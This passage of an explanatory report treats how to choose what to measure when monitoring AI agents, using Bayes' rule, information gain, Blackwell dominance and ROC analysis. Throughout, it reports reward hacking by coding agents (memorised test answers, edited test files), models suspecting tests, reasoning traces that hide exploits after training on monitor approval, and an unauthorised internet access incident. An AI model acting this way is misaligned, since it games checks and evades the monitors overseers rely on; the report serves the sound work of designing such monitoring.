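# Choosing What to Measure When Monitoring AI Systems That May Adapt to Being Monitored

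## What a monitor can observe and what it wants to know

Monitoring an AI system means collecting evidence about its work and judging whether that work is acceptable. The monitor may be a person, a program or another AI model. It rarely has the time or money to examine everything, so somebody has to decide beforehand which evidence to collect: the finished product, the record of steps, the system's written reasoning, or the numbers inside its neural network. Statisticians call the study of such choices experimental design. Their standard methods assume that an object stays the same however the experimenter chooses to measure it. That assumption is doubtful for an AI system, because its instructions may mention the monitor, and its developers may train it on the measurements or use them to decide whether to keep a model.

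Coding agents, which write, run and revise software with little human help, illustrate the problem. A developer gives the agent a description of a program and a set of automated tests. The agent may write a program that does what the description asks, or one that only makes the tests pass, for instance by storing the expected answers and returning them. Researchers call this shortcut reward hacking. The tests pass either way. The hidden state is which kind of program the agent wrote, because the monitor needs to determine this but cannot observe it directly.

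*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tried to expose this state in 30 programming tasks. The agents could see tests that exercised each feature alone, but not a second set that combined the same features without adding requirements. In a database task, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in one query. The gap was the visible pass rate minus the hidden one. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, yet the worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution ran under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those over 25,000. One supposed compiler was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. A gap shows that the visible results overstated the work, but it is not enough to distinguish a shortcut from an honest failure to make the features work together. The weaker models, which one would expect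 to fail honestly more often, had the larger gaps.

So the monitor has to decide what counts as a violation before it measures anything. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the test files as reward hacking, even if the agent's program is correct, but does not count reading them. Such rules can greatly affect the result. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. METR warned that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

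*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which a prompt leads to written reasoning, the prompt and reasoning lead to an output, and the prompt and output together determine the attribute that the monitor cares about. On that account, a reader with unlimited skill and patience could determine the attribute from the output alone. The state is hidden because doing so can take too much effort. For example, the largest SpecBench task has a reference solution of about 110,000 lines, more than anyone would have the patience to check.

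### The channels

A channel is one source of signals that the monitor can choose to collect. The most obvious is the final output, the program that the agent hands over, which shows the result but not how the agent reached it. Tests on the program are easy to run but cover only what somebody thought to test. Human reading covers more but takes up reviewers' limited time, and Zhao and colleagues observe that agents now produce more code than any developer can review.

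The action log lists the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and changed, and its calls to other programs. It shows an edit to a test file even when the finished program looks unremarkable. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* therefore looks both for submitted code that returns stored answers and for changed test files, and warns that the two checks can disagree because they use different evidence. Logs are hard to monitor mainly because they are long. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes agents whose steps each look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company therefore built a monitor that reads the entire sequence and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. Every false alarm interrupts someone's work, and OpenAI says it has kept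 tuning a deliberately conservative first version to interrupt less.

The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes before its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives a structural reason to expect evidence in the trace. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers and can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the text already written. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. Models also tend to write down their reasoning when they don't need to, though this habit is less dependable than the structural constraint. The trace may still be incomplete, because incriminating reasoning can stay in the network while the text looks harmless.

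OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) nevertheless holds that reading a model's reasoning traces can be far more effective than reading its actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), expects traces to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable, but bases this forecast on two measures it calls imperfect stand-ins.

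Traces are long, and they may contain users' private data or a developer's secrets. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) concludes that time and scale will mostly prevent human review in wide deployment, which leaves other models to read the traces. Access can also be limited. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI temporarily asked the UK's AI Security Institute to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models, and the institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

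Activations are the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on them, for example to separate deceptive from ordinary exchanges. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to the diagnostic question of what information a simple linear classifier can recover from a model's internal states. Probes need little extra computing power because the model has already computed the activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), they matched or beat monitors built on small language models while using orders of magnitude less computing power, and combining probes with language-model monitors worked better than using probes alone. However, a probe needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders seldom have, and it produces a score with no explanation that a reviewer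 could check.

The monitor can also test the agent, for example with a task that has a tempting shortcut and a proper solution the monitor already knows. The results apply to real work only if the agent behaves the same way in both settings. Exame reports an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts on one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes analysed from real use of Codex, the company's coding agent. It is less clear whether this suspicion changes behaviour, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. Asking the model afterwards doesn't help much either, because, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, the answer does not show whether the model had recognised the test while it was working.

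Developers combine channels partly to spread these costs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes using activation probes first, then a model that reviews conversations, then investigating agents, and finally people. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the probes tolerate false alarms in order to catch more, and the expensive scrutiny goes to what the earlier layers pass along. Speed matters too, because a more accurate reading that arrives the next morning is of little use for stopping an incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in a September incident, the company's system flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later.

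### From a reading to a probability

Suppose a company gives a coding agent a steady stream of tasks. A violation is a task on which the agent makes the tests pass without doing what the description asks, and any other task counts as honest. The company monitors the agent through two channels. The action check is a program that scans the action log for suspicious steps, and the trace reader is a language model that reads the reasoning trace. Each channel either flags a task or does not. All numbers used in this example throughout the report are invented.

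Before reading anything, the company puts the probability of a violation at 0.1. This is the prior. The action check has a sensitivity of 0.6, meaning that it flags 60% of violations, and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, meaning that it flags 5% of honest tasks. The trace reader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. These rates are likelihoods: they give the probability of a reading when the state is known. The company needs the reverse, the probability of the state when the reading is known, or posterior. Bayes' rule supplies it:

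$$p(\text{state} \mid \text{reading}) = \frac{p(\text{state}) \times p(\text{reading} \mid \text{state})}{p(\text{reading})}$$

The denominator is the total probability of the reading, summed over all the states that could have produced it. A flag from the action check can come from a violation, with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, or from an honest task, with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The posterior probability of a violation is therefore 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045), or about 0.57. Although the check flags only one honest task in twenty, a flagged task still has about a 43% chance of being honest, because honest tasks are nine times as common as violations.

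The same sums for both channels, over 1,000 tasks of which 100 are violations:

| | Action check | Trace reader |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged (of 100) | 60 | 90 |
| Honest tasks flagged (of 900) | 45 | 90 |
| Probability of a violation after a flag | 57% | 50% |
| Probability of a violation after silence | 4.5% | 1.2% |

Neither channel is better in every respect. A flag from the action check is slightly stronger evidence than one from the trace reader, and the action check sends 105 tasks to reviewers instead of 180. But the absence of a flag from the trace reader is much more reassuring. Expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty from reading a channel, is one way to compare the channels on a single scale.

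### When the choice of channel changes the reading

The table relies on the ordinary measurement model, which statisticians write as

$$p(\text{reading} \mid \text{state})$$

Each channel has fixed rates, and they hold whether the company reads that channel on every task or once a month, alone or with others, for information or for punishment. A thermometer in a large lake comes close to this ideal. For a system that may respond to the monitoring, the model needs another term:

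$$p(\text{reading} \mid \text{state}, \text{design})$$

The design is the monitor's choice of which channels to read, how often to read each, and in what order. The ordinary model already allows a trace reader and an action check to give different readings. The extra term allows the *same* trace reader to have a sensitivity of 0.9 under one design and a lower one under another, for the same kind of violation. How the company uses the readings can matter as much as which ones it takes, so a full description of the design has to include how the company uses them.

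Adaptation is any change that the choice or use of channels causes in the monitored system. It can affect the prior or the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Behaviour change affects the prior. If the agent commits fewer violations because the company reads its log, p(state) depends on the design as well. The company may have hoped for this effect. If the violation rate fell from 0.1 to 0.05 and the action check otherwise stayed the same, a flag would be correct 39% of the time instead of 57%. Signal change affects the likelihood, because the violations continue but the channel reveals them less, or more, than it did before.

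An extreme case shows why the company must distinguish between the two. Suppose the traces change until the trace reader flags violations only as often as honest work, 10% of the time. The lack of a flag then provides no information, so the probability that an unflagged trace hides a violation is the original 10%. A company that still relies on the old rates will calculate 1.2%. It will also see flags fall from 180 to 100 per 1,000 tasks, which looks like an improvement.

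Anwar and colleagues show formally that how much a trace adds to a monitor's accuracy depends on the trained model that writes it, not just on the task. They also found that traces can become less revealing even when training puts no pressure on them. Such a decline would make the company's table as unreliable as adaptation would, but it is not adaptation because the monitoring did not cause it.

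### Three routes of adaptation

An AI system can respond to monitoring within a task, because its output depends on everything in its input, including any mention of a monitor or signs that the task is a test. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) compared episodes with and without a cue that someone was watching. In a sales setting, the untrained base model raised the possibility of a test in 25% of the monitored episodes and 10% of the unmonitored ones. In a type-checking setting, the figures were 16% and 17%. Because the results differed between settings, a company could not assume either one for its own tasks.

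Training on the signal works more slowly, and its effects last longer. If the company rewards the agent for a clean report from the trace reader, training strengthens whatever produces clean reports, including both honest work and violations with innocent-looking traces. In one experiment by Anwar and colleagues, a model earned reward both for its answers to maths problems and for reasoning that a monitor approved. By the end, the monitor classified the reasoning as genuine, but the answers still exploited a flaw in the marking.

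Developers can select for models that mention fewer violations in their traces without using the monitor's signal as a reward. If two candidate models commit violations equally often but one mentions them less, a developer who releases the candidate with fewer flags will pick that one. Korbak and colleagues see a similar possibility in the repair of training environments, which they call evolutionary pressure. Developers read traces to find and close the loopholes that a model exploits, so the loopholes that no trace mentions stay open for the next training run.

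None of these routes requires the model or anyone else to intend to deceive. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, compare AI evaluation with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that recognised the official test and changed how the car ran. They add that an AI model can come to fit its test conditions without any such instruction. That seems right, though they go too far in suggesting that models learn from an evaluation while it is still running. A model with fixed weights can respond to cues in its input, but a lasting change requires further training or a replacement model. The company's 0.9 might therefore hold for months and then stop holding when it installs a new version of the agent.

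## Measuring how much a channel tells about the hidden state

If the rates in its table hold, the company can calculate how useful a channel will be before reading it. A reading can make the company less uncertain about a task and change what it does about that task, but it doesn't always do both. The trace reader removes more uncertainty than the action check, but if investigations are expensive enough, only the action check helps the company decide what to do.

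### Entropy and expected information gain

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy:

$$H(\text{state}) = -\sum_{\text{state}} p(\text{state}) \log_2 p(\text{state})$$

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. If the probability of a violation is 0.1, the formula gives 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.469 bits. This is less than half the entropy of the coin toss, because someone who always guessed "honest" would be right nine times out of ten.

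Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed scoring an experiment by how much it should reduce entropy on average. The trace reader flags 18% of tasks. For these, the probability of a violation is 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit. For the other 82%, the probability is 0.012 and the entropy is 0.095 bits. The average entropy is 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.095 = 0.258 bits. The reduction from the original 0.469 bits, called the expected information gain, is 0.211 bits. For the action check, the average entropy is 0.105 × 0.985 + 0.895 × 0.263 = 0.339 bits, and the gain is 0.130 bits.

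A flag from the trace reader more than doubles the company's uncertainty, because a task that was probably fine is now about equally likely to be fine or not. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) explain in *Optimal experimental design* that entropy has to fall only on average over the possible readings. This average is never higher than the entropy before the reading, and the two are equal only if the reading is independent of the state.

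Expected information gain is the same quantity as mutual information, which measures how far two things are from being independent. To see why, write both entropies as sums over every combination of state and reading. The entropy before the reading is the average of −log₂ p(state), and the average entropy afterwards is the average of −log₂ p(state | reading). Subtracting one from the other gives

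$$\sum p(\text{state}, \text{reading}) \log_2 \frac{p(\text{state} \mid \text{reading})}{p(\text{state})}$$

By the definition of conditional probability, p(state | reading) equals p(state, reading) / p(reading). Substituting this gives the usual formula for mutual information:

$$I(\text{state}; \text{reading}) = \sum p(\text{state}, \text{reading}) \log_2 \frac{p(\text{state}, \text{reading})}{p(\text{state})\, p(\text{reading})}$$

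The denominator is how often the combination would occur if the reading were independent of the state. The formula treats state and reading alike, so the company can also calculate the gain as the entropy of the readings minus the part that is noise, meaning the entropy that would remain even if the company knew the state. The trace reader's flags have an entropy of 0.680 bits, of which 0.469 are noise, so the gain is again 0.211 bits. A channel that flagged half of all tasks at random would have one bit of entropy, but all of it would be noise, so the gain would be zero.

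The first of the two sums is also an average over the four things that can happen to a task:

| Trace reader | Share of tasks | log₂ (posterior / prior) of the true state |
|---|---|---|
| Violation, flag | 9% | +2.32 |
| Honest task, flag | 9% | −0.85 |
| Violation, no flag | 1% | −3.04 |
| Honest task, no flag | 81% | +0.13 |

The weighted average is 0.211. In the negative rows, the reading misled the company by making the true state look less likely than before. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) makes the same point about a related measure for single cases, where a negative value means a model would have predicted better without the input.

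Lindley meant his measure for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. When the unknown is continuous, designers often use Fisher information instead, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the readings change with it. Huan and colleagues assume throughout that the prior does not depend on the design. For the company, this means violations make up 10% of tasks whichever channel it reads, so none of these calculations allows for behaviour change.

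### What a reading is worth

Huan and colleagues present Lindley's measure, the expected information gain, as one case of a general scheme in which the designer assigns a utility to every combination of design, reading and state, then picks the design with the highest expected utility. They cite a 1979 argument by the statistician José Bernardo to show how it fits. If the decision is what probability to report for each state, and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the true state, then the average improvement in score from taking the reading is exactly the expected information gain. But a company with a queue of suspicious tasks has to decide which tasks to investigate, which is a different decision from reporting a probability.

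Suppose a missed violation costs the company 5 units and an investigation costs 1. Suppose also that an investigation always finds any violation and prevents the damage. Without a reading, investigating every task costs 1 per task and investigating none costs an expected 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the company would investigate none. With the trace reader, it can investigate only the flagged tasks, which costs 0.18 × 1 = 0.18 per task. It then misses one violation per hundred tasks, which costs 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 per task. The total is 0.23, so the reading saves 0.27 per task. This saving is the value of information, which is the expected loss under the best action without the reading minus the expected loss under the best action with it. With the action check, investigations cost 0.105 per task and misses cost 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, for a total of 0.305, so the action check is worth 0.195 per task.

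These values are the most the company should pay per task to run each channel. The trace reader is worth 0.075 more than the action check, so if it costs more than 0.075 extra per task to run, the company should choose the action check.

The ranking also depends on how much an investigation costs. Investigating is worthwhile when the probability of a violation times 5 exceeds the cost, so at a cost of 2.6 the probability has to exceed 0.52. A flag from the trace reader brings the probability only to 0.5, so the company wouldn't investigate with or without a flag, and reading the trace is worth 0. A flag from the action check brings it to 0.57, just enough to justify investigating. The company then saves 0.06 × 5 = 0.3 in damage and spends 0.105 × 2.6 = 0.273 on investigations, so the action check is worth 0.027.

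| Cost of an investigation | Value of trace reader | Value of action check | Value of a perfect reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.195 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 2.6 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The trace reader provides 0.211 bits and the action check 0.130 in every row, because the formula for entropy doesn't include the price of an investigation. Mutual information counts any justified shift in belief, whereas the value of information counts only shifts that change what somebody does. Much of the trace reader's information comes from the cases where it raises no flag. These justifiably reassure the company, but it wasn't going to investigate at 10% anyway.

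A company that knows its costs should therefore rank channels by value. Expected information gain makes more sense when the readings will serve many purposes or when nobody has decided how to use them yet.

At a cost of 2.6, small errors in the rates can also change the result. If the trace reader's false-alarm rate were 9% instead of 10%, a flag would mean a 52.6% chance of a violation, and the company should investigate. Not investigating would cost only about 0.005 per task, though, because the two actions are almost equally good near the threshold.

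### When one channel is better for every decision

The ranking of the two channels reverses at an investigation cost of 2. For some other pairs, the ranking never reverses, so the company can choose between them without knowing its costs. David Blackwell worked out when this happens. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) introduced an ordering in which one experiment ranks above another only if it is at least as good for every decision problem.

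Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, describes an experiment as a table with a row for each state and a column for each reading. The company's channels, with violations in the top row and flags in the left column, are

$$P_{\text{trace}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \qquad P_{\text{action}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.05 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

Garbling a channel means randomly replacing each reading, using fixed probabilities that don't depend on the state. Channel Q is a garbled version of channel P if Q = PM, where M is the table of replacement probabilities. By Blackwell's theorem, P is at least as good as Q for every decision and every prior if and only if Q is a garbled version of P.

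One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Someone who has P can add the noise herself and then do whatever someone with Q would have done, so she can't end up worse off.

For the other half, Börgers uses a game. Suppose P is at least as good as Q for every decision. One player picks a rule that attaches losses to the readings of Q, and the opponent picks a garbling of P that tries to do no worse than Q under that rule. By assumption, the opponent can succeed against any one rule. Because the game has an equilibrium, some single garbling must also succeed against every rule. If this garbling made some reading more likely in some state than it is under Q, the first player could win by attaching a loss only to that reading in that state. So no reading can be more likely in any state than it is under Q, and since the probabilities in each row add up to 1, the garbled table must be identical to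 Q's.

For example, a score dominates a flag made from it. If a program rates each trace from 0 to 100 and raises a flag above 70, the flag is a garbled version of the score, so a company never benefits from keeping only the flags, except by saving on storage costs.

Neither of the company's channels dominates the other, because no garbling turns one into the other. Discarding a random third of the trace reader's flags lowers its sensitivity to 0.6 with the fewest possible false alarms, but its false-alarm rate is then 6.7%, still above the action check's 5%. Raising the action check's sensitivity to 0.9 requires randomly flagging three-quarters of the tasks it had passed, which increases its false-alarm rate to 76%.

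When there are only two states, a graph gives the same answer. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the highest sensitivity a channel allows at each false-alarm rate. The trace reader's curve runs in straight lines from (0, 0), where the company investigates nothing, through (0.1, 0.9), where it investigates the flagged tasks, to (1, 1), where it investigates everything. The company can reach the points in between by investigating a random share of the tasks. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the action check catches 60% of violations and the trace reader catches 45%. At 10%, they catch 62% and 90%. The curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 6.7%.

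Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when the hidden state has two possible values, channels can be compared using only their rates of false alarms and misses. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) shows that one channel dominates another exactly when its ROC curve is at least as high everywhere, regardless of the prior. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2022) explains that the ROC curve is equivalent to the distribution of posteriors that a channel would produce from even odds, so for a yes-or-no state the curve contains everything a decision-maker could need to know about the channel.

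If one channel dominates another, any sensible measure of information should score it at least as high. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, made this one of a minimal set of requirements, and mutual information satisfies it. *Gaining (Mutual) Information about Quark/Gluon Discrimination* (2014), a physics paper, proves that a variable with a better ROC curve everywhere has higher mutual information with the truth, but notes that higher mutual information alone does not show which variable is better. The trace reader's higher score of 0.211 bits therefore rules out the possibility that the action check dominates it, but does not show that the trace reader is better.

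Many pairs of channels can't be ranked this way, and one response has been to consider fewer decisions. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes an ordering by the statistician Erich Lehmann that covers only problems in which states and actions have a natural order and higher states call for higher actions, as when a more serious violation calls for a heavier response. Lehmann's ordering ranks more pairs than Blackwell's, but it can't help this company, because with two states it too requires one ROC curve to be higher everywhere.

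*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) defines the informativeness gap as the largest advantage one predictor has over another in any decision, with payoffs scaled so that the result of any given action differs by at most 1 between the two states. By the paper's formula, the trace reader's greatest advantage over the action check is 0.053, and the action check's greatest advantage over the trace reader is 0.015. If one channel dominated, the other's figure would be zero. The trace reader's advantage is greatest when a 4.5% chance of a violation is enough to justify an investigation, and the action check's is greatest when it takes a 50% chance. Because these are extreme cases, the figures are a poor guide to a typical decision, but they suggest that a company with no idea of its costs would risk less by choosing the trace reader.

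All these comparisons assume that the company's posteriors are correct. Feng and colleagues give an example of a weather forecaster who says 99% whenever it is going to rain and 1% whenever it is not. These forecasts separate the two outcomes perfectly, but for some decisions, a person who takes the numbers literally does worse than with a forecaster who says 50% every day. So a highly informative channel can still lead to bad decisions if the company has the wrong rates in its table.

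### Rare violations and the low end of the curve

People often summarise an ROC curve by the area under it, which is the average sensitivity over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. The trace reader has a much larger area, 0.90 against 0.775. But the average weights every false-alarm rate equally, and most of those rates are useless for monitoring rare events.

To see which part of the curve matters, let p be the violation rate, c the cost of an investigation and L the cost of a missed violation. A small rise in the false-alarm rate costs the company c for each additional honest task it investigates, and honest tasks make up 1 − p of the total. A small rise in sensitivity saves L − c for each additional violation it catches, and violations make up p of the total. The company breaks even when

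$$\frac{\text{rise in sensitivity}}{\text{rise in false-alarm rate}} = \frac{c\,(1-p)}{p\,(L-c)}$$

*The VOROS* (2024) draws the same trade-off as straight lines of equal cost across the ROC plot, with a slope that depends on the relative cost of the two errors. At the company's original figures the slope is 2.25, so a channel must add at least 2.25 points of sensitivity for each percentage point of false alarms. Both channels exceed this, with the trace reader adding 9 points and the action check adding 12.

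Suppose another company has the same costs and channels, but violations make up only 2.5% of its tasks. The slope rises to 9.75, the same as for the first company when an investigation costs 2.6, and the trace reader is again worth nothing. A task it flags now has a 19% chance of being a violation, just under the 20% that justifies an investigation at a cost of 1. The action check is worth 0.011.

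At one violation per thousand tasks, the slope is about 250, so even a channel that caught every violation would need a false-alarm rate below 0.4% before its flags justified an investigation. The first 0.4% of the horizontal axis can contribute at most 0.004 to the area under the curve. Two channels could therefore have nearly equal areas even if one was excellent in this range and the other was useless there.

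Rarity has this effect when the harm from a miss stays the same. If violations were a hundred times rarer but each did a hundred times the damage, the slope would be about 2, much as it was at the start, and a fairly high false-alarm rate would be acceptable if the company had enough reviewers. In a million tasks the trace reader would raise about 100,000 false alarms, and if the reviewers could handle only a fraction of them, the low-false-alarm end of the curve would matter again.

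Some evaluators prefer the precision-recall curve for rare events. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flags that are correct, which falls as violations become rarer. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that a classifier whose curve is higher everywhere on one plot is also higher everywhere on the other, but an advantage over only part of one curve need not carry over. It also notes that a classifier that dominates across a population can still do worse on particular subgroups. A trace reader might be better overall but miss one kind of violation that the action check reliably catches.

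### Information that a limited monitor can use

A flag is a single yes or no, so any monitor can easily read it. The trace behind it may run to thousands of words, and how much a monitor learns from it depends on how well it reads. Mutual information and Blackwell's ordering don't account for this, because they assume a reader with unlimited computing power.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use intercepted encrypted messages to illustrate the difficulty. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because a reader with infinite computing power could decipher them, but they are nearly worthless to anyone else. The final output of a coding agent presents the same problem. If, as Anwar and colleagues suppose, the prompt and output together determine whether the agent committed a violation, they contain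 all 0.469 bits, but the company doesn't have the computing power to extract them.

Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family of predictors, which they write as 𝒱. The family might be all linear classifiers, or all the language models that a company can afford to run. The uncertainty that remains after a reading is the average penalty of the best predictor in the family:

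$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(\text{state} \mid \text{reading}) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f(\text{state} \mid \text{reading})\right]$$

The penalty is large when the predictor gave the true state a low probability, and "inf" means the lowest value that any member of the family can reach or approach. Usable information, also called 𝒱-information, is the fall in this uncertainty compared with having no reading:

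$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\text{reading} \to \text{state}) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(\text{state}) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(\text{state} \mid \text{reading})$$

If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues require the family to always allow a predictor to ignore the reading, so usable information is never negative.

Suppose the company replaces its trace reader with a stronger model that has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02 on the same traces. The information extracted rises from 0.211 to 0.353 bits even though the agent and its traces have not changed, because the measurement depends on the reader as well as the traces.

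Usable information can also violate the data processing inequality, the rule in Shannon's theory that no computation on a signal can increase its mutual information with anything else. Deciphering a message adds no Shannon information, but it greatly increases what an ordinary reader can use. This is a good reason to use computing power to prepare the evidence a monitor reads. A program that sorts a long action log by file adds no new facts, but it may make an edit to a test file much easier for a weak model or a tired reviewer to notice.

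The same considerations apply to activation probes. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, suggests ranking the internal representations of language models by Blackwell's ordering, and notes that practical tests for this do not yet exist. However, such a ranking ignores how hard the information is to extract. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that if any function can serve as the predictor, two representations that can be converted into each other are equally useful. Reversibly scrambled activations would therefore rank equal to the originals, even if a linear probe worked on only one of the two. *Conditional probing* instead measures what a representation adds to a baseline. It trains one predictor on both and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the representation, then subtracts the second predictor's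 performance from the first's. A company that already reads traces could use this to find out whether access to the activations is worth paying for.

### Estimating information from samples

The company can estimate the mutual information of a flag from a set of tasks whose true state it has established. It counts the flagged and unflagged violations and the flagged and unflagged honest tasks, then puts the frequencies into the formula.

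This method fails for whole traces. Hardly any two traces are the same, so a table of frequencies would list every trace once, with a single state. Applying the formula to that table would make the traces appear to reveal the state completely, even if they were random strings. Lists of thousands of activations have the same problem. Statisticians call such data high-dimensional.

The usual remedy is to train a classifier on some of the investigated tasks and measure its average penalty on others. A classifier's true average penalty is never below the entropy that remains after the reading, so subtracting the measured penalty from the original entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from sampling error. For a yes-or-no state, the original entropy depends only on the violation rate, which is much easier to estimate than anything about the traces.

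McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on all lower bounds on mutual information that hold with high confidence for any data distribution. With N ≥ 50 samples, such a bound will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The limit exists because samples miss rare events. An event with probability below 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of not appearing in N samples. Two distributions can therefore produce similar samples even when one has far less mutual information than the other, and a bound that is valid for both must be low. With a million samples, such a bound can certify at most about 47 bits, and certifying 300 bits would require around 10⁴⁴ samples.

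Earlier researchers had claimed that a popular neural-network estimator needed far fewer samples, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof. Their limit does not hinder the company, because its hidden state has an entropy of only 0.469 bits. It would matter for measuring the information shared by two signals that each carry many bits, such as a full reasoning trace and the activations that produced it.

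Usable information is easier to estimate, and Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that shrinks with more samples and grows with more complex predictors. The bound is loose at the company's scale. Suppose the predictors always give probabilities between 1% and 99%, and the company has investigated 10,000 tasks. At 90% confidence, the guaranteed margin of error is more than 0.3 bits even before allowing for the predictors' complexity. That margin is larger than all the information the trace reader provides. The actual error will usually be much smaller, but the company would have to show this another way, such as by repeating the estimate on fresh tasks.

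A lower bound can show that a channel contains at least a certain amount of information, but not that it contains no more. If a classifier extracts 0.15 bits from the traces, and the sampling error is small, then the traces contain at least 0.15 bits for tasks like those in the sample. If another classifier extracts 0.05 bits from the activations, the activations don't necessarily contain less, because the second classifier may be worse. A result near zero doesn't justify dropping a channel either, since an encrypted trace would produce the same result for any reader without the key.

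## Optimal design when several unknowns matter at once

So far the hidden state has been the answer to a yes-or-no question about a single task. The company may also want to know how strongly its agent tends to cut corners across a family of tasks, such as everything it does in one customer's code. Readings that depend on this tendency often depend on other things too. For instance, an agent may express doubt in its reasoning trace because it is considering a shortcut or because the task is hard.

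Let x₁ be the tendency to cut corners and x₂ the difficulty of the tasks. The company wants to know x₁. Statisticians call x₂ a nuisance parameter, because the company doesn't need its value but can't interpret the readings without allowing for it.

The company can collect three scores for each family of tasks. Each is a weighted sum of the two unknowns plus random noise, so its two weights describe it:

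| Channel | Weights on (x₁, x₂) | What it might be |
|---|---|---|
| u | (1, 0) | Suspicious steps in the action log |
| v | (0, 2) | Number of files the agent had to open |
| w | (1, 1) | Doubt expressed in the reasoning trace |

The noise in each score has variance 1. Before any reading, x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

### Fisher information

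With several unknowns, Fisher information (how sharply the probabilities of the readings change with them) is a matrix:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p(\text{reading} \mid x, \text{design}) \; \nabla \log p(\text{reading} \mid x, \text{design})^{\top}\right]$$

Here ∇ is the list of slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂, and the average is over the readings that those values would produce. For the company's channels, the formula reduces to multiplying the weights by each other:

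$$F_u = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad F_v = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad F_w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Doubling a weight quadruples the information, which is why the matrix for v has a 4. The last matrix has off-diagonal 1s because w combines the unknowns, so a rise in x₁ and an equal fall in x₂ would cancel out.

Kurniawan, Neilsen and colleagues (2024), in *An information-matching approach to optimal experimental design and active learning*, point out that the information from independent readings adds up, and that F does not depend on what the readings turn out to be. The company can therefore compare designs before it collects anything. It adds the matrices of the channels it is considering to the prior precision, which is the inverse of the prior covariance matrix and here equals the identity matrix. The total, M, is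 the posterior precision, and the diagonal of its inverse gives the posterior variances. For u and w together,

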